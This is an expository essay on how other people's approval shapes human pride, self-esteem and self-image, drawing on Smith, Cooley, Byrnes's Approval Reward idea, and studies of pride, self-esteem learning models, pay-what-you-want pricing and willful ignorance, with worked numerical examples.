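The idea that people see themselves through others' eyes is much older than research on reward. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith argued that someone who grew up without company could no more judge their own character than the look of their own face, because they would lack the mirror that other people provide. Once a person has learned how others respond to conduct, they can examine their own from the viewpoint of an "impartial spectator", an imagined observer who knows the facts and has no stake in them.

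The American sociologist Charles Horton Cooley called the result the "looking-glass self" in *Human Nature and the Social Order* (1902). He divided it into three parts: imagining how we appear to another person, imagining how they judge that appearance, and a feeling about ourselves such as pride or mortification. He also noted that the feeling depends on who the other person is. For example, we are ashamed to seem cowardly in front of someone brave. Byrnes describes the same three parts in the same order, and also proposes how the feeling changes what a person wants.

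Smith would have resisted part of this account, because he held that people want to deserve praise as well as receive it, and that a sensible person takes little pleasure in unearned praise. Byrnes could explain much of this by saying that the person imagines a different observer. An observer who knew the whole truth would not be impressed by someone who took credit for another person's work, so imagining that observer would be unpleasant. But Smith's spectator can also overrule the people one knows. The embarrassed reader could ask whether a fair-minded stranger would see anything wrong with an evening in bed with a book. If the imagined observer is built only from the reactions of particular friends, it is unclear how it could reach a different verdict from theirs.

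### Does pride follow what other people value?

The psychologist Daniel Sznycer and his colleagues tested the link between pride and other people's opinions in many countries. *Pride*, an overview from the University of California, Santa Barbara, explains their theory. Early humans depended on help from their group, so they benefited from knowing how much more others would value them for a given act. Sznycer and colleagues propose that the pride people expect to feel is an estimate of this. A hunter deciding whether to pursue a difficult animal could then weigh the meat and the admiration it would bring against the effort. Expected pride should therefore be in proportion to the audience's opinion. If it were too weak, people would miss chances to become valued, and if it were too strong, they would waste effort and annoy others by expecting too much deference.

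The researchers wrote short descriptions of acts and traits about skill, parenting, leadership, trade and similar matters. In each country, one group rated how positively they would view a person who fitted each description, and a separate group rated how proud they would feel to be that person. No one gave both kinds of rating, so no one could make their two sets of answers agree.

*Cross-cultural regularities in the cognitive architecture of pride* (Sznycer and colleagues, 2017) covered 25 acts and traits and 2,085 people in 16 countries. The average correlation between pride and the local audience's ratings was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The average was 0.75 with audiences in the other countries. *Invariances in the architecture of pride across small-scale societies* (2018) covered 567 people in ten communities in Central and South America, Africa and Asia.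 The average correlation in these communities was 0.66 with the local audience and 0.29 with the other communities' audiences.

These correlations compare group averages, which are much steadier than individual answers. They show that the acts that impress a community are the ones its members expect to be proud of, but not that each person's pride closely follows the opinions of the people around them.

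Two further studies in the United States and India refined the result. In one, separate groups rated how much pride, happiness, excitement or amusement they would feel. When the researchers compared all four emotions at once, only pride predicted the audience's ratings in both countries, so people were not just giving high ratings to anything pleasant. The other study added acts that the researchers expected Indians but not Americans to value, and vice versa. UCSB reports that pride followed the foreign audience's ratings only where these agreed with the local ones.

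Byrnes would expect all this, but a simpler explanation also fits. People in the same community tend to share values. Someone may be proud of being honest because they value honesty, and their neighbours may admire honesty because they value it too. Pride and admiration would then go together even if nobody imagined an audience. The comparison between India and the United States doesn't rule this out, since people's own values also vary from place to place.

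People who move to a new community could help separate the explanations, because their values no longer match their audience's. UCSB suggests that their pride will not fit the new community's values at first but will adjust with experience. For a rough calculation with the learning rule, suppose the walker moves to a town full of readers and now imagines reactions worth −0.1 to their walks. At the same learning rate of 0.2, the value of "me, out walking alone" falls from 0.09 to just below zero after three repetitions. People probably don't disown a hobby that quickly. Either real learning is much slower, or people who have moved keep imagining their old friends' reactions. The second possibility would explain how someone can feel proud of something that nobody around them values, but a study would then have to find out whose reactions people imagined.

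### Other explanations of a flattering self-image

Robert Trivers, in *The Folly of Fools* (2011), and Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson, in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), argue that people evolved to deceive themselves because someone who believes their own flattering story is less likely to give themselves away when telling it. On this view, the person who claims to love walking is trying to impress their friends and does it better by being sincere. Byrnes thinks a specific instinct for self-deception is implausible as neuroscience.

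The two theories predict different things when there is nobody to persuade. For example, a young writer may idolise an author who died a century ago. Byrnes would expect the author's imagined approval to affect which desires the writer identifies with. If self-deception exists to win people over, it should be strongest when a real audience is present and a lot depends on convincing it. Trivers could reply that an evolved tendency need not switch off when it is useless, so the writer's case alone would not decide between the theories. Comparing how self-images change as the stakes rise would tell us more.

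Byrnes used to favour an explanation based on motivated reasoning, in which people believe something because it is pleasant to believe. In *[Valence series] 4. Valence & Liking / Admiring*, he compares a food snob who says "I love fine chocolate" with a dieter who has the same kind of craving but says "I have an urge to eat fine chocolate". He wrote that people draw the boundary of the self partly by choice, and choose whatever makes them feel best about themselves. He has since withdrawn that passage and now holds the view described earlier, that people infer what they want from what they find themselves planning for.

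He concedes in *[Intuitive self-models] 3. The Active Self* that the two explanations mostly lead to the same predictions. The predictions should differ when people get unwelcome evidence about themselves. Suppose the dieter learns from an old diary that they spent weeks planning trips to chocolate shops. If people infer their desires from their plans, the dieter should start saying they love chocolate, even though it is embarrassing. If people believe what is comfortable, the dieter should keep calling the desire an urge and find some excuse for the diary.

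Another possibility is that people only ever want prestige, and seek approval as a way of getting it. Suppose you have good news for a friend. On the prestige theory, you look forward to telling her because she will think slightly better of you from then on. Byrnes thinks her being pleased with you is already the reward, and any gain in standing is incidental. He regards this as a minor dispute about what is in a person's mind when the reward arrives, since both theories predict much the same behaviour. Their predictions might differ for a stranger on a train whom you will never see again. Telling the stranger something that delights them earns no lasting prestige, though a person who usually gains from pleasing people might do it out of habit. The studies of pride fit a desire for prestige as well as they fit Approval Reward, so they don't help decide between the two.

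Other researchers think that people have separate psychological mechanisms for norms. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes mechanisms by which people learn the rules around them, follow them and punish those who break them. The walker may simply have absorbed the rule that sensible people go outdoors. If so, people should also adopt rules from those whose approval means nothing to them. The teenagers who ignore 40-year-olds are only weak evidence against this, because a mechanism for learning norms could also lead people to learn more from some people than from others.

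### Can approval explain punishment?

Wanting approval gives people an obvious reason to follow norms. Byrnes thinks it also gives them a reason to enforce those norms. If your friends admire honesty, criticising a liar in front of them helps them associate you with honesty.

A reader of his work objected that this assumes what it should explain. Criticising the liar impresses your friends only if they already know that people punish what they disapprove of. In a group where nobody had ever punished anyone, the first person to do it could not expect approval. So nobody would start, and nobody would see examples to learn the pattern from. Sympathy for victims could explain why people punish harmful acts, but people also punish harmless ones, such as wearing the wrong clothes.

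Byrnes replied with a two-step explanation, and the first step does not involve approval. Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one. Beth makes Alice's evening worse by arguing for sushi, so Alice begins to see her as an enemy and gets angry. This step relies on two rewards that Byrnes distinguishes from Approval Reward in *Social drives 1*, one for seeing enemies suffer and one for provoking them. Because such quarrels are common, everyone learns that people who are angry at someone usually dislike what that person is doing.

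People who know this can use it. Suppose Carol admires Doris, who loves baggy jeans. If Carol gets angry at Ella for wearing skinny jeans, Doris will conclude that Carol firmly favors baggy ones. Carol expects this and finds the thought rewarding, so getting angry at Ella seems like a good idea to her. Byrnes adds that Carol may work herself up into real anger or may just act angry.

This reply removes the circularity, but only by accepting the reader's main point that approval could not have started punishment by itself. Byrnes also has not worked out how someone like Beth turns from a friend into an enemy in Alice's mind, and the reader found the reply plausible only if that gap could be filled. If Byrnes is right, people should punish harmless offences mainly when someone whose opinion matters to them is watching, whereas dedicated machinery for norms could make them do so without an audience.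 This difference is hard to test, because Carol can be alone with Ella and still imagine what Doris would say.

### People who don't seem to need approval

Byrnes's account assumes that approval is rewarding in itself, and not just something people everywhere learn to seek because being liked leads to so many other good things. In *[Valence series] 4. Valence & Liking / Admiring*, he gives several reasons to think this desire is innate. It appears early in life and very reliably, its strength varies from person to person, and people can't stop caring about being liked even when nothing depends on it. He also argues that the desire is hard to explain as a learned one. In his view, people can pursue a distant benefit if they have it in mind, but otherwise they learn to seek something only if a reward follows within a second or so. Since people seldom think about the long-term advantages of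 popularity when they enjoy a compliment, he concludes that the compliment itself must be rewarding.

His most unusual evidence concerns sociopaths, people who exploit others with little guilt or concern for them. He thinks low arousal is the cause in many of them. In the formula above, a low value of a shrinks every social reward, however pleased or displeased the other person seems. Hunger and other drives that don't depend on this factor would keep their normal strength. In social life, such people would have to rely on what they had learned about which behaviour gets them what they want, so they would show how people seek approval when it is only a strategy.

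The psychologist Martha Stout spent almost 25 years listening to patients whom sociopaths had harmed. She says the best clue for recognising a sociopath is an appeal for pity. Her example is a husband who beats his wife and then sits at the kitchen table with his head in his hands, moaning that he can't control himself. Byrnes points out that appealing for pity is an effective way to get favours, yet most people do it sparingly. He says this is because being pitied is unpleasant for someone who wants to be admired, though it doesn't bother someone who doesn't.

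The argument is ingenious but rests on thin evidence. Stout's patients had all been harmed, so the sociopaths they met may have been unusually manipulative. Byrnes adds that he has known two people he believes to be sociopaths, and that both appealed to pity a lot. Sociopaths may also appeal to pity because, unlike most people, they wouldn't feel bad about deceiving someone kind. On Byrnes's own theory, the same circuit produces both compassion and the wish for approval, so low arousal should weaken both. We can't tell from the appeals for pity which of the two is missing.

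Byrnes reports that M. E. Thomas, who describes herself as a sociopath, says she doesn't have a sense of self in the way most people do. If thoughts about oneself get much of their valence from imagined approval, someone who gets little reward from approval should have weaker feelings about what kind of person they are. They might like both reading and walking without regarding either as more truly their own. Thomas's remark is one person's description of herself, and she may mean something else by it. But researchers could ask a larger group of people with low arousal which of their desires feel like intrusions, and whether their friends' opinions affect the answer.

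## Ratings from strangers: an experiment on how self-esteem is learned

If other people's approval affects how we see ourselves, researchers should be able to observe the change in an experiment. *Neural and computational processes underlying dynamic changes in self-esteem* (Will, Rutledge and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 40 young adults in a brain scanner at University College London, excluding four others who fell asleep during the scan. A week beforehand, each participant wrote a personal profile for an online database. The researchers told them that 184 strangers would read it and decide whether they liked the person. In fact, a computer generated all the verdicts.

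Participants also believed that the strangers fell into four groups according to how many people's profiles they had liked. On each trial, participants saw a stranger's name and a colour that showed which group the stranger was in. They guessed whether this person liked them, waited six seconds, and saw a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The groups gave a thumbs up 85%, 70%, 30% and 15% of the time, and participants knew the order of the groups but not the percentages. Everyone received 80 thumbs up and 80 thumbs down, and another 24 trials gave no feedback. After every two or three trials, participants answered "How good do you feel about yourself at this moment?" on a sliding scale.

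Self-esteem rose most when someone from the harshest group approved, and fell most when someone from the kindest group disapproved. When participants later watched strangers judge another participant in the same way, their own self-esteem didn't change, which suggests that they hadn't moved the slider up after a thumbs up just because they thought they were supposed to. They also seem to have believed that the strangers were real. In a game after the scan, Will and colleagues let participants share £5 with some of the raters, and participants gave more to those who had approved of them.

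### Self-esteem over three ratings

The model that best explained the answers has two parts. One tracks how much approval a participant expects from each group, using the learning rule from the first section. Let *r* be the verdict (+1 for approval, −1 for disapproval, 0 for none) and *E* the verdict expected from that group. The prediction error, or surprise, is *r* − *E*, and each surprise moves *E* by a small fraction η of its size. The other part turns surprises into self-esteem:

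self-esteem = w₀ + w₁ · (s₀ + γs₁ + γ²s₂ + …) + ε

Here s₀ is the latest surprise, s₁ the one before it, and so on. The baseline w₀ is the level a person's self-esteem returns to, and w₁ is how strongly surprises move self-esteem. The forgetting factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes older surprises count for less, and ε is random noise. On average, w₀ was 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, w₁ was 0.04, γ about 0.65 and η 0.04.

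Suppose someone with these average values has correctly learned what to expect. The kindest group approves 85% of the time and disapproves 15%, so *E* is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7. For the harshest group it is −0.7. Leaving out the noise, three invented verdicts give:

| Rater's group | Expected | Verdict | Surprise | Weighted sum of surprises | Self-esteem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kindest | 0.70 | +1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.742 |
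| Harshest | −0.70 | +1 | 1.70 | 0.65 × 0.30 + 1.70 = 1.90 | 0.806 |
| Kindest | 0.71 | −1 | −1.71 | 0.65 × 1.90 − 1.71 = −0.48 | 0.711 |

Two of the three strangers approved, yet this person feels slightly worse about themselves than at the start. If self-esteem depended on the verdicts alone, with the same weights, it would end at 0.733, just above the baseline.

The model also implies that steady approval does not raise self-esteem once a person expects it. With accurate expectations, a rater from the kindest group produces a surprise of 0.3 on 85% of trials and −1.7 on the other 15%, which averages to zero. The average is also zero for the harshest group. So someone surrounded by admirers should feel no better about themselves from moment to moment than someone surrounded by critics, unless their baselines differ.

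Will and colleagues compared this idea with a model in which only the verdicts mattered. For the typical participant, surprises explained 31% of the variation in self-esteem, while verdicts alone explained 18%. In another rival model, self-esteem rose as soon as a participant saw that the next rater came from a kind group. That model fitted slightly better, but not by enough to justify its extra parameter. Mood seems to work differently, because earlier studies found that it improves when people learn they might be about to win something. The best model still left most of the variation in self-esteem unexplained, and the correlation between expectations and self-esteem was only −0.06 after the researchers controlled for the verdict.

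The result could also arise if participants were calmly estimating their own likeability, whether or not approval was rewarding. Approval from someone who likes almost nobody is better evidence of being likeable than approval from someone who likes almost everybody, so they would respond most to the harshest group's approval. But someone making that estimate shouldn't forget the evidence as quickly as participants did. With γ at 0.65, a surprise keeps less than 8% of its effect after six more verdicts.

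This rapid forgetting also limits what the experiment can show about learned values, which by definition last. The lasting part of self-esteem is w₀, which the model takes as given. A scanning session might show how a compliment raises someone's self-esteem for a minute or two, but not how years of compliments could have set their baseline.

### A speedometer for approval

Some of the same researchers later asked whether beliefs would explain the ratings better than learned associations. Their new model, in *Self-esteem depends on beliefs about the rate of change of social approval* (Low, Hopper and colleagues, 2022), counts approvals and disapprovals from each group, so it includes how sure a person is about their chance of approval. Someone who has counted one approval and three disapprovals expects approval a quarter of the time, and so does someone who has counted ten and thirty. One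 more approval raises the first person's estimate to 40%, but the second person's only to 27%.

In this model, self-esteem reflects a belief about how fast approval is rising or falling. Low and colleagues compare self-esteem to a speedometer. The model did better than the older one in two datasets, mainly because it did far better for about a tenth of the participants. The researchers found no sign that people learned at different rates from approval and disapproval. Guessing the verdict correctly didn't seem to raise self-esteem, though they hadn't designed the task to test this.

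Most of the data came from the two scanning studies by Will and colleagues, so this is not an independent replication. The *Longitudinal THRIVE study protocol* describes plans to use a modified version of the task with young people who had difficult childhoods, which may provide new data.

### What the brain scans add

In the 2017 study, surprises about approval correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, an area deep in the brain that also responds when people get more money than they expected. Changes in self-esteem correlated with activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that is active when people judge how much something is worth to them. Will and colleagues suggest that people may value themselves in much the same way they value anything else.

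The journal's referees were less sure. They pointed out that the activity linked to surprise extended into a neighbouring area that other studies had connected with rewards for other people. In response, Will and colleagues dropped their claim to have found a general-purpose learning mechanism. The referees also wanted a stricter statistical threshold, at which the prefrontal result was no longer significant, but the researchers defended the result with a different test. Their next study used the stricter threshold from the start and again found prefrontal activity linked to changes in self-worth, though its peak was about 1.5 centimetres from the original one.

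Approval doesn't always produce a reward response. In *Wanting to like*, Hughes, Leong and colleagues (2018) showed 22 single heterosexual men photographs of women and asked how attractive they found each one. The men then saw how attractive each woman had supposedly found them, but these ratings were random. Activity in reward areas rose after favourable ratings only when the men had already liked the woman. This fits Byrnes's idea that the reward depends on who is approving. But Hughes and colleagues think approval is valuable because it brings us closer to people we like, which would make it partly a means to something else. Neither experiment tests the circuit Byrnes proposes for Approval Reward.

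### Low opinions that are hard to change

People with low self-esteem have a poor opinion of themselves that is stable over the years, yet it swings more from moment to moment. To study this, Will, Moutoussis and colleagues (2020), in *Neurocomputational mechanisms underpinning aberrant social learning in young adults with low self-esteem*, recruited from the top and bottom tenths of a group of 2,402 young people. They scanned 31 people with high self-esteem and 30 with low while they did almost the same task.

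Everyone received equal numbers of approvals and disapprovals. The low group still predicted approval less often, especially from the mildly friendly raters, who approved 67% of the time. They expected those raters to like them on 66% of trials, compared with 83% in the high group. They were also slower to change their expectations, with a typical learning rate of 0.01 against 0.05. Closing half the gap between a wrong expectation and the truth takes about 14 ratings at 0.05 and 69 at 0.01, but each group of raters had only about 46 members. The low group did not have this difficulty when predicting how strangers would judge somebody else.

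Their self-worth nevertheless varied more during the task. Will and colleagues explain this by saying that people with low self-esteem give surprises too little weight when learning what to expect from others, and too much when deciding how they feel about themselves. If so, they would feel better after each unexpected compliment but not learn to expect the next one.

The evidence is stronger for slow learning than for oversensitivity. The two groups didn't differ reliably in w₁, the weight on surprises. The support for oversensitivity comes from an exploratory correlation of −0.36 between w₁ and self-esteem on the day of the scan. The low-self-esteem group was also more anxious and depressed, so low self-esteem may not be what slowed their learning. The study confirmed the link between surprise and the striatum, but not an earlier finding that the insula, another brain area, responded more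 strongly to surprise in vulnerable people.

### Believing the compliments

Most people seem to err in the opposite direction. Korn and colleagues reported in *Positively Biased Processing of Self-Relevant Social Feedback* (2012) that people whose character was rated by peers they had just met changed their opinion of themselves more after good news than after bad. For example, someone who thinks they are moderately polite might move halfway towards a flattering rating but only a quarter of the way towards an insulting one. Bownds wrote in *Brain imaging of the positive bias we place on social feedback* (2012) that activity in the medial prefrontal cortex predicted how strong a person's bias was.

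Vanity can't be the whole explanation, because the German participants of 2012 showed the same bias when the ratings were about someone else, as Korn et al. note in *Cultural influences on social feedback*. In that later study, they also looked for a difference between cultures in this bias and found none.

Low and colleagues found no such bias, but their participants were learning what groups of strangers would say about them, whereas Korn's were deciding what they themselves were like. A person can learn accurately that a group is hostile and still think the group is wrong. In the 2017 study, some participants did show a different favourable bias. They kept predicting approval from groups they had learned were unfriendly, although most predictions about those groups were of disapproval.

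A favourable self-image can also arise without any preference for good news. *A newly detected bias in self-evaluation* (Deffuant, Roubin and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,509 people in which sensitivity to feedback tended to fall as self-evaluation rose. As a result, equal praise and blame can leave people thinking slightly better of themselves. Suppose praise and blame both move a person's self-evaluation by 0.2 when it is at 0, by 0.18 when it is at 0.2, and by 0.22 when it is at −0.2. Starting from 0, praise followed by blame takes it to 0.2 and then 0.02, while blame followed by praise takes it to −0.2 and then 0.02.

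Recent models also include people's explanations for the feedback. In *Causal attributions shape the formation of novel ability self-beliefs*, the best model of how people form beliefs about their own ability had separate learning rates for good and bad surprises, and it reduced learning when people attributed the result to something outside themselves. A student who blames a bad mark on a noisy exam room would therefore learn less from it about their own ability.

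### Is self-esteem a gauge of acceptance?

The psychologist Mark Leary and his colleagues proposed in the 1990s that self-esteem works like a fuel gauge for acceptance. *Longitudinal effects of social media feedback on psychological distress in young adults* summarises this "sociometer theory" as the view that self-esteem rises when people feel accepted and falls when they feel rejected or ignored, which helps them monitor their standing with others. On this theory, trying to raise self-esteem directly would be like pushing the gauge's needle, because people need acceptance itself.

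Will and colleagues think their results support the theory with one correction: self-esteem tracks recent changes in acceptance rather than the total. The journal's referees had objected to an earlier draft that none of the data directly tested the limits of the theory. Every participant was waiting for strangers to judge them, so the experiment could show that approval affects self-esteem but couldn't rule out other influences.

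The main objection is that some self-esteem doesn't follow other people's opinions. A person may be proud of a decision that all their friends condemn. *Trait self-esteem and neural activities related to self-evaluation and social feedback* describes a view that self-esteem starts as a feeling about oneself, which then shapes judgments and behaviour. The 2020 study gives this view some support. The low and high self-esteem groups received the same mixture of verdicts, but their average self-worth during the task was 0.62 and 0.80. Participants' self-esteem scores on the day of the scan also correlated at 0.74 with their scores at recruitment, on average more than two years earlier.

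Defenders of the theory can say that the baseline reflects acceptance and rejection from long ago. This is plausible, but the theory becomes hard to refute if any self-esteem without a present audience is attributed to a past or imaginary one. A study that followed people for years could help by testing whether the baseline changes after they join a more accepting group.

An experiment that used no fake feedback suggests that people also judge themselves by their own conduct. In *When Collaboration Falters*, Moutoussis, Gosalia and colleagues (2025) had people meet in pairs, then play a game against a program that imitated their partner's stated preferences. Participants knew they were playing a program. Each side could invest in cooperating or take advantage of the other. After every few rounds, participants saw what both sides had contributed and rated how much they approved of themselves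 and of their partner. In the pilot study of 24 people, participants approved of themselves more than of their partners. The researchers proposed that people compare a partner with their ideal partner, but judge themselves by whether they acted well given how the partner behaved. Someone could then approve of their own stinginess towards a cheat without knowing what the cheat thought of it.

None of these experiments shows that self-esteem influences which plans people choose. In the scanner, participants chose only whether to predict a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Afterwards they gave more money to raters who had liked them, but they may have been returning a kindness. In the 2017 model, approval raises momentary self-esteem only until the person comes to expect that approval, which makes momentary self-esteem an odd thing to aim for. A test would have to let people choose between plans that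 differ in what they would show about the person, and measure what people would give up for the more flattering one.

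## Paying what you want and choosing not to know: self-image when nobody is watching

Gneezy, Gneezy and colleagues (2012), in *Pay-What-You-Want, Identity and Self-Signaling in Markets*, ran such a test on sightseeing boats. A photographer took a picture of each group before it boarded, and the prints were for sale on a display board when the passengers came back. A print cost the usual $15 on 20 cruises and $5 on another 20, and on 20 more the passengers could pay whatever they wanted. All of them heard that the regular price was $15.

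When their photo cost $15, 23% of passengers bought it, and when it cost $5, 64% did. When they could name the price, only 55% bought, and buyers paid $6.43 on average.

People who care only about the photo and their money should buy at least as often when they can name the price as when it costs $5, since anyone happy to pay $5 could still pay that or less. Gneezy and colleagues think some passengers wanted to pay little but didn't buy the photo because doing so would have made them feel cheap. Paying $5 wasn't stingy when the company had set that price.

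The result has other possible explanations. Some passengers may have walked on to avoid the effort of deciding on a fair price. Others may have been embarrassed in front of the person selling the photos, which would be a concern about social image.

### A charity and an envelope

Two further experiments by the same team change what a freely chosen payment would show about the person paying, rather than comparing free choice with a low fixed price.

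The first experiment took place at a large amusement park, where people could pay what they wanted for a photo of themselves on a ride. On two days the park kept all the money, and 8.39% of 28,263 riders bought a photo, paying $0.92 on average. On two other days half of each payment went to a well-known charity for seriously ill patients, and 4.49% of 25,968 riders bought one, paying $5.33 on average. The share of buyers fell by nearly half even though the photo had become a better purchase for anyone who cared about the charity. Gneezy and colleagues suggest that the charity raised the price that seemed right. Fifty cents may be an acceptable price for a souvenir but seems stingy as a donation to seriously ill patients.

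Some riders may have disliked finding a donation attached to their souvenir. Embarrassment in front of the queue seems a less likely explanation, because in another version with the charity, a screen at the till showed each payment to the people waiting behind and made no significant difference. The cashier presumably saw the payment in both versions, though.

At Der Wiener Deewan, a restaurant in Vienna, customers help themselves from a buffet and pay what they want. Gneezy and colleagues randomly assigned tables to different ways of paying. Some of the 257 customers paid a cashier at the counter. Others received an envelope containing €20 in change, so that they could pay an exact sum, and dropped it into a box near the entrance. They could have paid nothing and kept the €20 too, but nobody did. Customers at the counter paid €4.66 on average, and those with the envelope paid €0.71 more.

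If people paid mainly to impress the owner, they should have paid more at the counter than anonymously. But the effect of anonymity is fragile. It disappeared among customers who learned that others had paid €6 on average on an earlier day, and it shrank when the team took customers' ages into account. Being trusted with €20 might also have made people more generous. Gneezy and colleagues claim only that an audience sometimes reduces what people pay.

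### Learning about oneself from one's own acts

According to the psychologist Daryl Bem's 1972 self-perception theory, as Bénabou and Henkel (2025) summarise it in *Identity as Self-Image*, people can't observe their own motives directly, so they infer them from what they do and the circumstances in which they do it. They therefore need evidence even of their own generosity. Someone who puts €6 in an unmarked envelope can conclude that they are a fair person, but if the owner is watching, they may decide that they only paid because of the owner.

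Economists added that people can foresee such conclusions and choose their acts accordingly. Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec, and separately Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, built models of this, which is self-signalling in the sense introduced in the first section. In a simple version,

utility = material payoff + λ × belief that one is a good person, given the act

The belief is a probability between 0 and 1. The weight λ is how much the person would value going from being sure they are bad to being sure they are good.

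Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, supplies the belief. Take a passenger who thinks there is a 0.5 chance that they are generous. Assume that when people can name their price, one generous person in ten would pay as little as $5, and nine stingy people in ten would. After choosing to pay $5, the passenger's belief in their own generosity is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.1

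If $5 is the fixed price, generous and stingy people are equally likely to pay it, so the belief stays at 0.5.

Suppose the photo is worth $8 to this passenger and λ is 10. At a fixed price of $5, they gain 3 and their self-image doesn't change, so they buy. If they choose to pay $5, they still gain 3, but the fall in belief from 0.5 to 0.1 subtracts 10 × 0.4 = 4. That leaves a total of −1, so they would rather go without the photo.

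This reproduces the result from the boats only if the passenger considers no other price. They could also take the photo and pay nothing. The full totals in the table assume that $9 is what a decent person would pay and that paying nothing would convince the passenger that they are stingy.

| What the passenger does | Photo minus price | Belief | Total if λ = 10 | Total if λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
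| Walks away | 0 | 0.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Buys at a fixed $5 | 3 | 0.5 | 8 | 13 |
| Chooses to pay $5 | 3 | 0.1 | 4 | 5 |
| Chooses to pay nothing | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Chooses to pay $9 | −1 | 0.5 | 4 | 9 |

With λ at 10, the best choice for someone who can name the price is to take the photo and pay nothing. The loss from seeing themselves as stingy is at most 10 × 0.5 = 5, which is less than the photo is worth to them. Walking away becomes the best choice only when λ is above 16. The theory can therefore explain the missing buyers only if they care a great deal about their self-image compared with what the photo is worth to them.

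The same reasoning applies to the amusement park. Suppose λ is 20 and a rider values the photo at $3. If $1 seems a decent price, the rider pays it, gains $2 and keeps their self-image. If the charity raises the decent price to $5, the rider doesn't buy, because paying $5 would leave them $2 worse off and paying less would hurt their self-image by more than the photo is worth. A rider who values the photo at $7 buys in both cases, and pays $5 with the charity. The park would therefore have fewer buyers with the charity, but each would pay more.

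For the restaurant, suppose eight in ten generous customers pay well whether or not anyone is watching. If only two in ten stingy customers pay well when alone, someone who does so can raise their belief in their own generosity from 0.5 to 0.8. If the owner's presence makes six in ten stingy customers pay well, the belief rises only to 0.57. With λ at 10, paying well is worth 3 to a customer's self-image when they are alone and 0.7 when somebody is watching. Impressing the owner also has value, so an audience could still increase payments overall if that value is larger than the loss in self-image value.

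### How can anyone fool themselves this way?

A passenger who walks away to avoid feeling cheap presumably knows why, so walking away should damage their self-image too. Bénabou and Henkel accept this. In their framework, people learn something new about themselves from an act only if they later remember the act but have forgotten the motive. After a year, the passenger may remember not buying a photo on the boat and assume that they didn't like it. People turn down photos for many innocent reasons, so the passenger learns little about themselves from the memory.

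Alternatively, people may not fully see through their own excuses. Bénabou and Henkel cite experiments in which people who used fairly transparent excuses felt less responsible for the selfish results they had arranged. The belief in the formula would then be biased, and Bayes' rule would not describe it correctly.

In *Actions and the Self*, Regner and Matthey (2021) set up a game in which these two ideas lead to different predictions. One player sent money to another, who then decided how much to send back, but the return payment might not go through. If a $5 payment has only a one in five chance of going through, promising it costs $1 on average, so people can show themselves that they are generous at a fifth of the usual price. Self-signalling predicts that people will promise more as the chance of payment falls. People looking for an excuse may instead tell themselves that the promise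 hardly matters and promise less. Regner and Matthey concluded that self-deception was prevalent. This conflicts with the version of the theory in which people draw accurate conclusions from what they do, but not with the broader claim that people protect their self-image.

### Choosing not to know

If people protect their self-image, they should also avoid information that would make a selfish act look selfish. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Xi Jason Kuang tested this in 2007 with a game in which a player chooses between option A, which pays them $6, and option B, which pays them $5. The choice also determines what another person gets, and there are two equally likely versions of the game. In one, A gives the other person $1 and B gives them $5, so the two people's interests conflict. In the other, A gives the other person $5 and B gives them $1, so A is better for both. The player can click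 a button to find out which version they are in, and doing so is free.

When players knew that their interests conflicted, 74% took $5 instead of $6 so that the other person would get four dollars more. Among players who had to click to find out whether their interests conflicted, 44% didn't click, and nearly nine in ten of those took the $6. The experiment was small, with 32 players in the hidden version and 19 in the comparison group.

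A player who would give up the dollar if they knew the facts has a good reason to click. A player who wouldn't loses nothing by clicking. So neither concern for the other person nor plain selfishness explains why people would actively avoid the information, but the self-signalling formula can. Take λ = 2 and assume these beliefs:

- A player who knows there is a conflict and takes the $6 believes with probability 0.1 that they are good, for a total of 6.2.
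- If they choose B instead, the belief is 0.8 and the total is 6.6, so an informed player gives up the dollar.
- If they look and find no conflict, they take the $6 with their belief still at 0.5, for a total of 7.

Looking is therefore worth 6.8 on average. Suppose taking the $6 without looking lowers the belief only slightly, to 0.45. The total is then 6.9, so the player prefers not to know. If the player judges not looking more harshly, and the belief falls to 0.3, the total is 6.6 and they look. So ignorance works as an excuse only for people who judge it much less harshly than knowing selfishness.

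Grossman and van der Weele (2017) developed this idea into a full model in *Self-image and willful ignorance in social decisions*. A player who stays ignorant can go on believing that they would have done the right thing had they known. The model makes several predictions that don't follow from caring about results or about other people's opinions, and Grossman and van der Weele report that their experiments support these predictions. According to an earlier working paper, *Self-image and strategic ignorance in moral dilemmas*, some people paid to stay ignorant, and many looked up the other person's payoff only after deciding. Laziness or lack of interest don't easily explain the delay, because the information was the same before and after the decision, but afterwards it could no longer put the player under any obligation.

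Bénabou and Henkel describe a related experiment by Marta Serra-Garcia and Nora Szech (2022). Participants could open an envelope that was equally likely to contain a $10 donation to charity or nothing. They then chose between donating the contents and taking about $2.50 for themselves. Slightly less than half left the envelope closed when both options were free. About 30% did so when leaving it closed cost ten cents, and about 70% did so when opening it cost ten cents. Many people evidently prefer not to know, but some will choose differently to save ten cents.

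Some people also avoid the decision entirely. In a 2006 experiment by Dana and two other colleagues, players could divide $10 with a stranger or leave with $9, in which case the stranger would never hear about the game. About 28% left, although they could have stayed and kept the full $10. They may have been protecting their social image as well as their self-image, since the stranger would have seen how they divided the money.

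Maja Adena and Steffen Huck (2020) studied opera house customers who saw a request to donate to disadvantaged schoolchildren while booking tickets online. Some customers who didn't donate had to tick either "I have donated already" or "No, thank you" to continue, while others could just continue. Customers donated less often when they could just continue. The opera house knew who had donated in both cases, so concern about its opinion can't explain the difference. Bénabou and Henkel suggest that a refusal is easier to forget when one doesn't have to state it. But having to tick a box also makes people notice the request, which alone could increase donations.

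### How much of the avoidance is about self-image?

Many researchers have repeated Dana, Weber and Kuang's game. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in games of this kind and found that 40% of participants avoided information that was easy to get. When people could avoid the information, they chose the altruistic option 15.6 percentage points less often than when everyone had it. Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know* reports these rates of altruistic choice as 39% and 55%.

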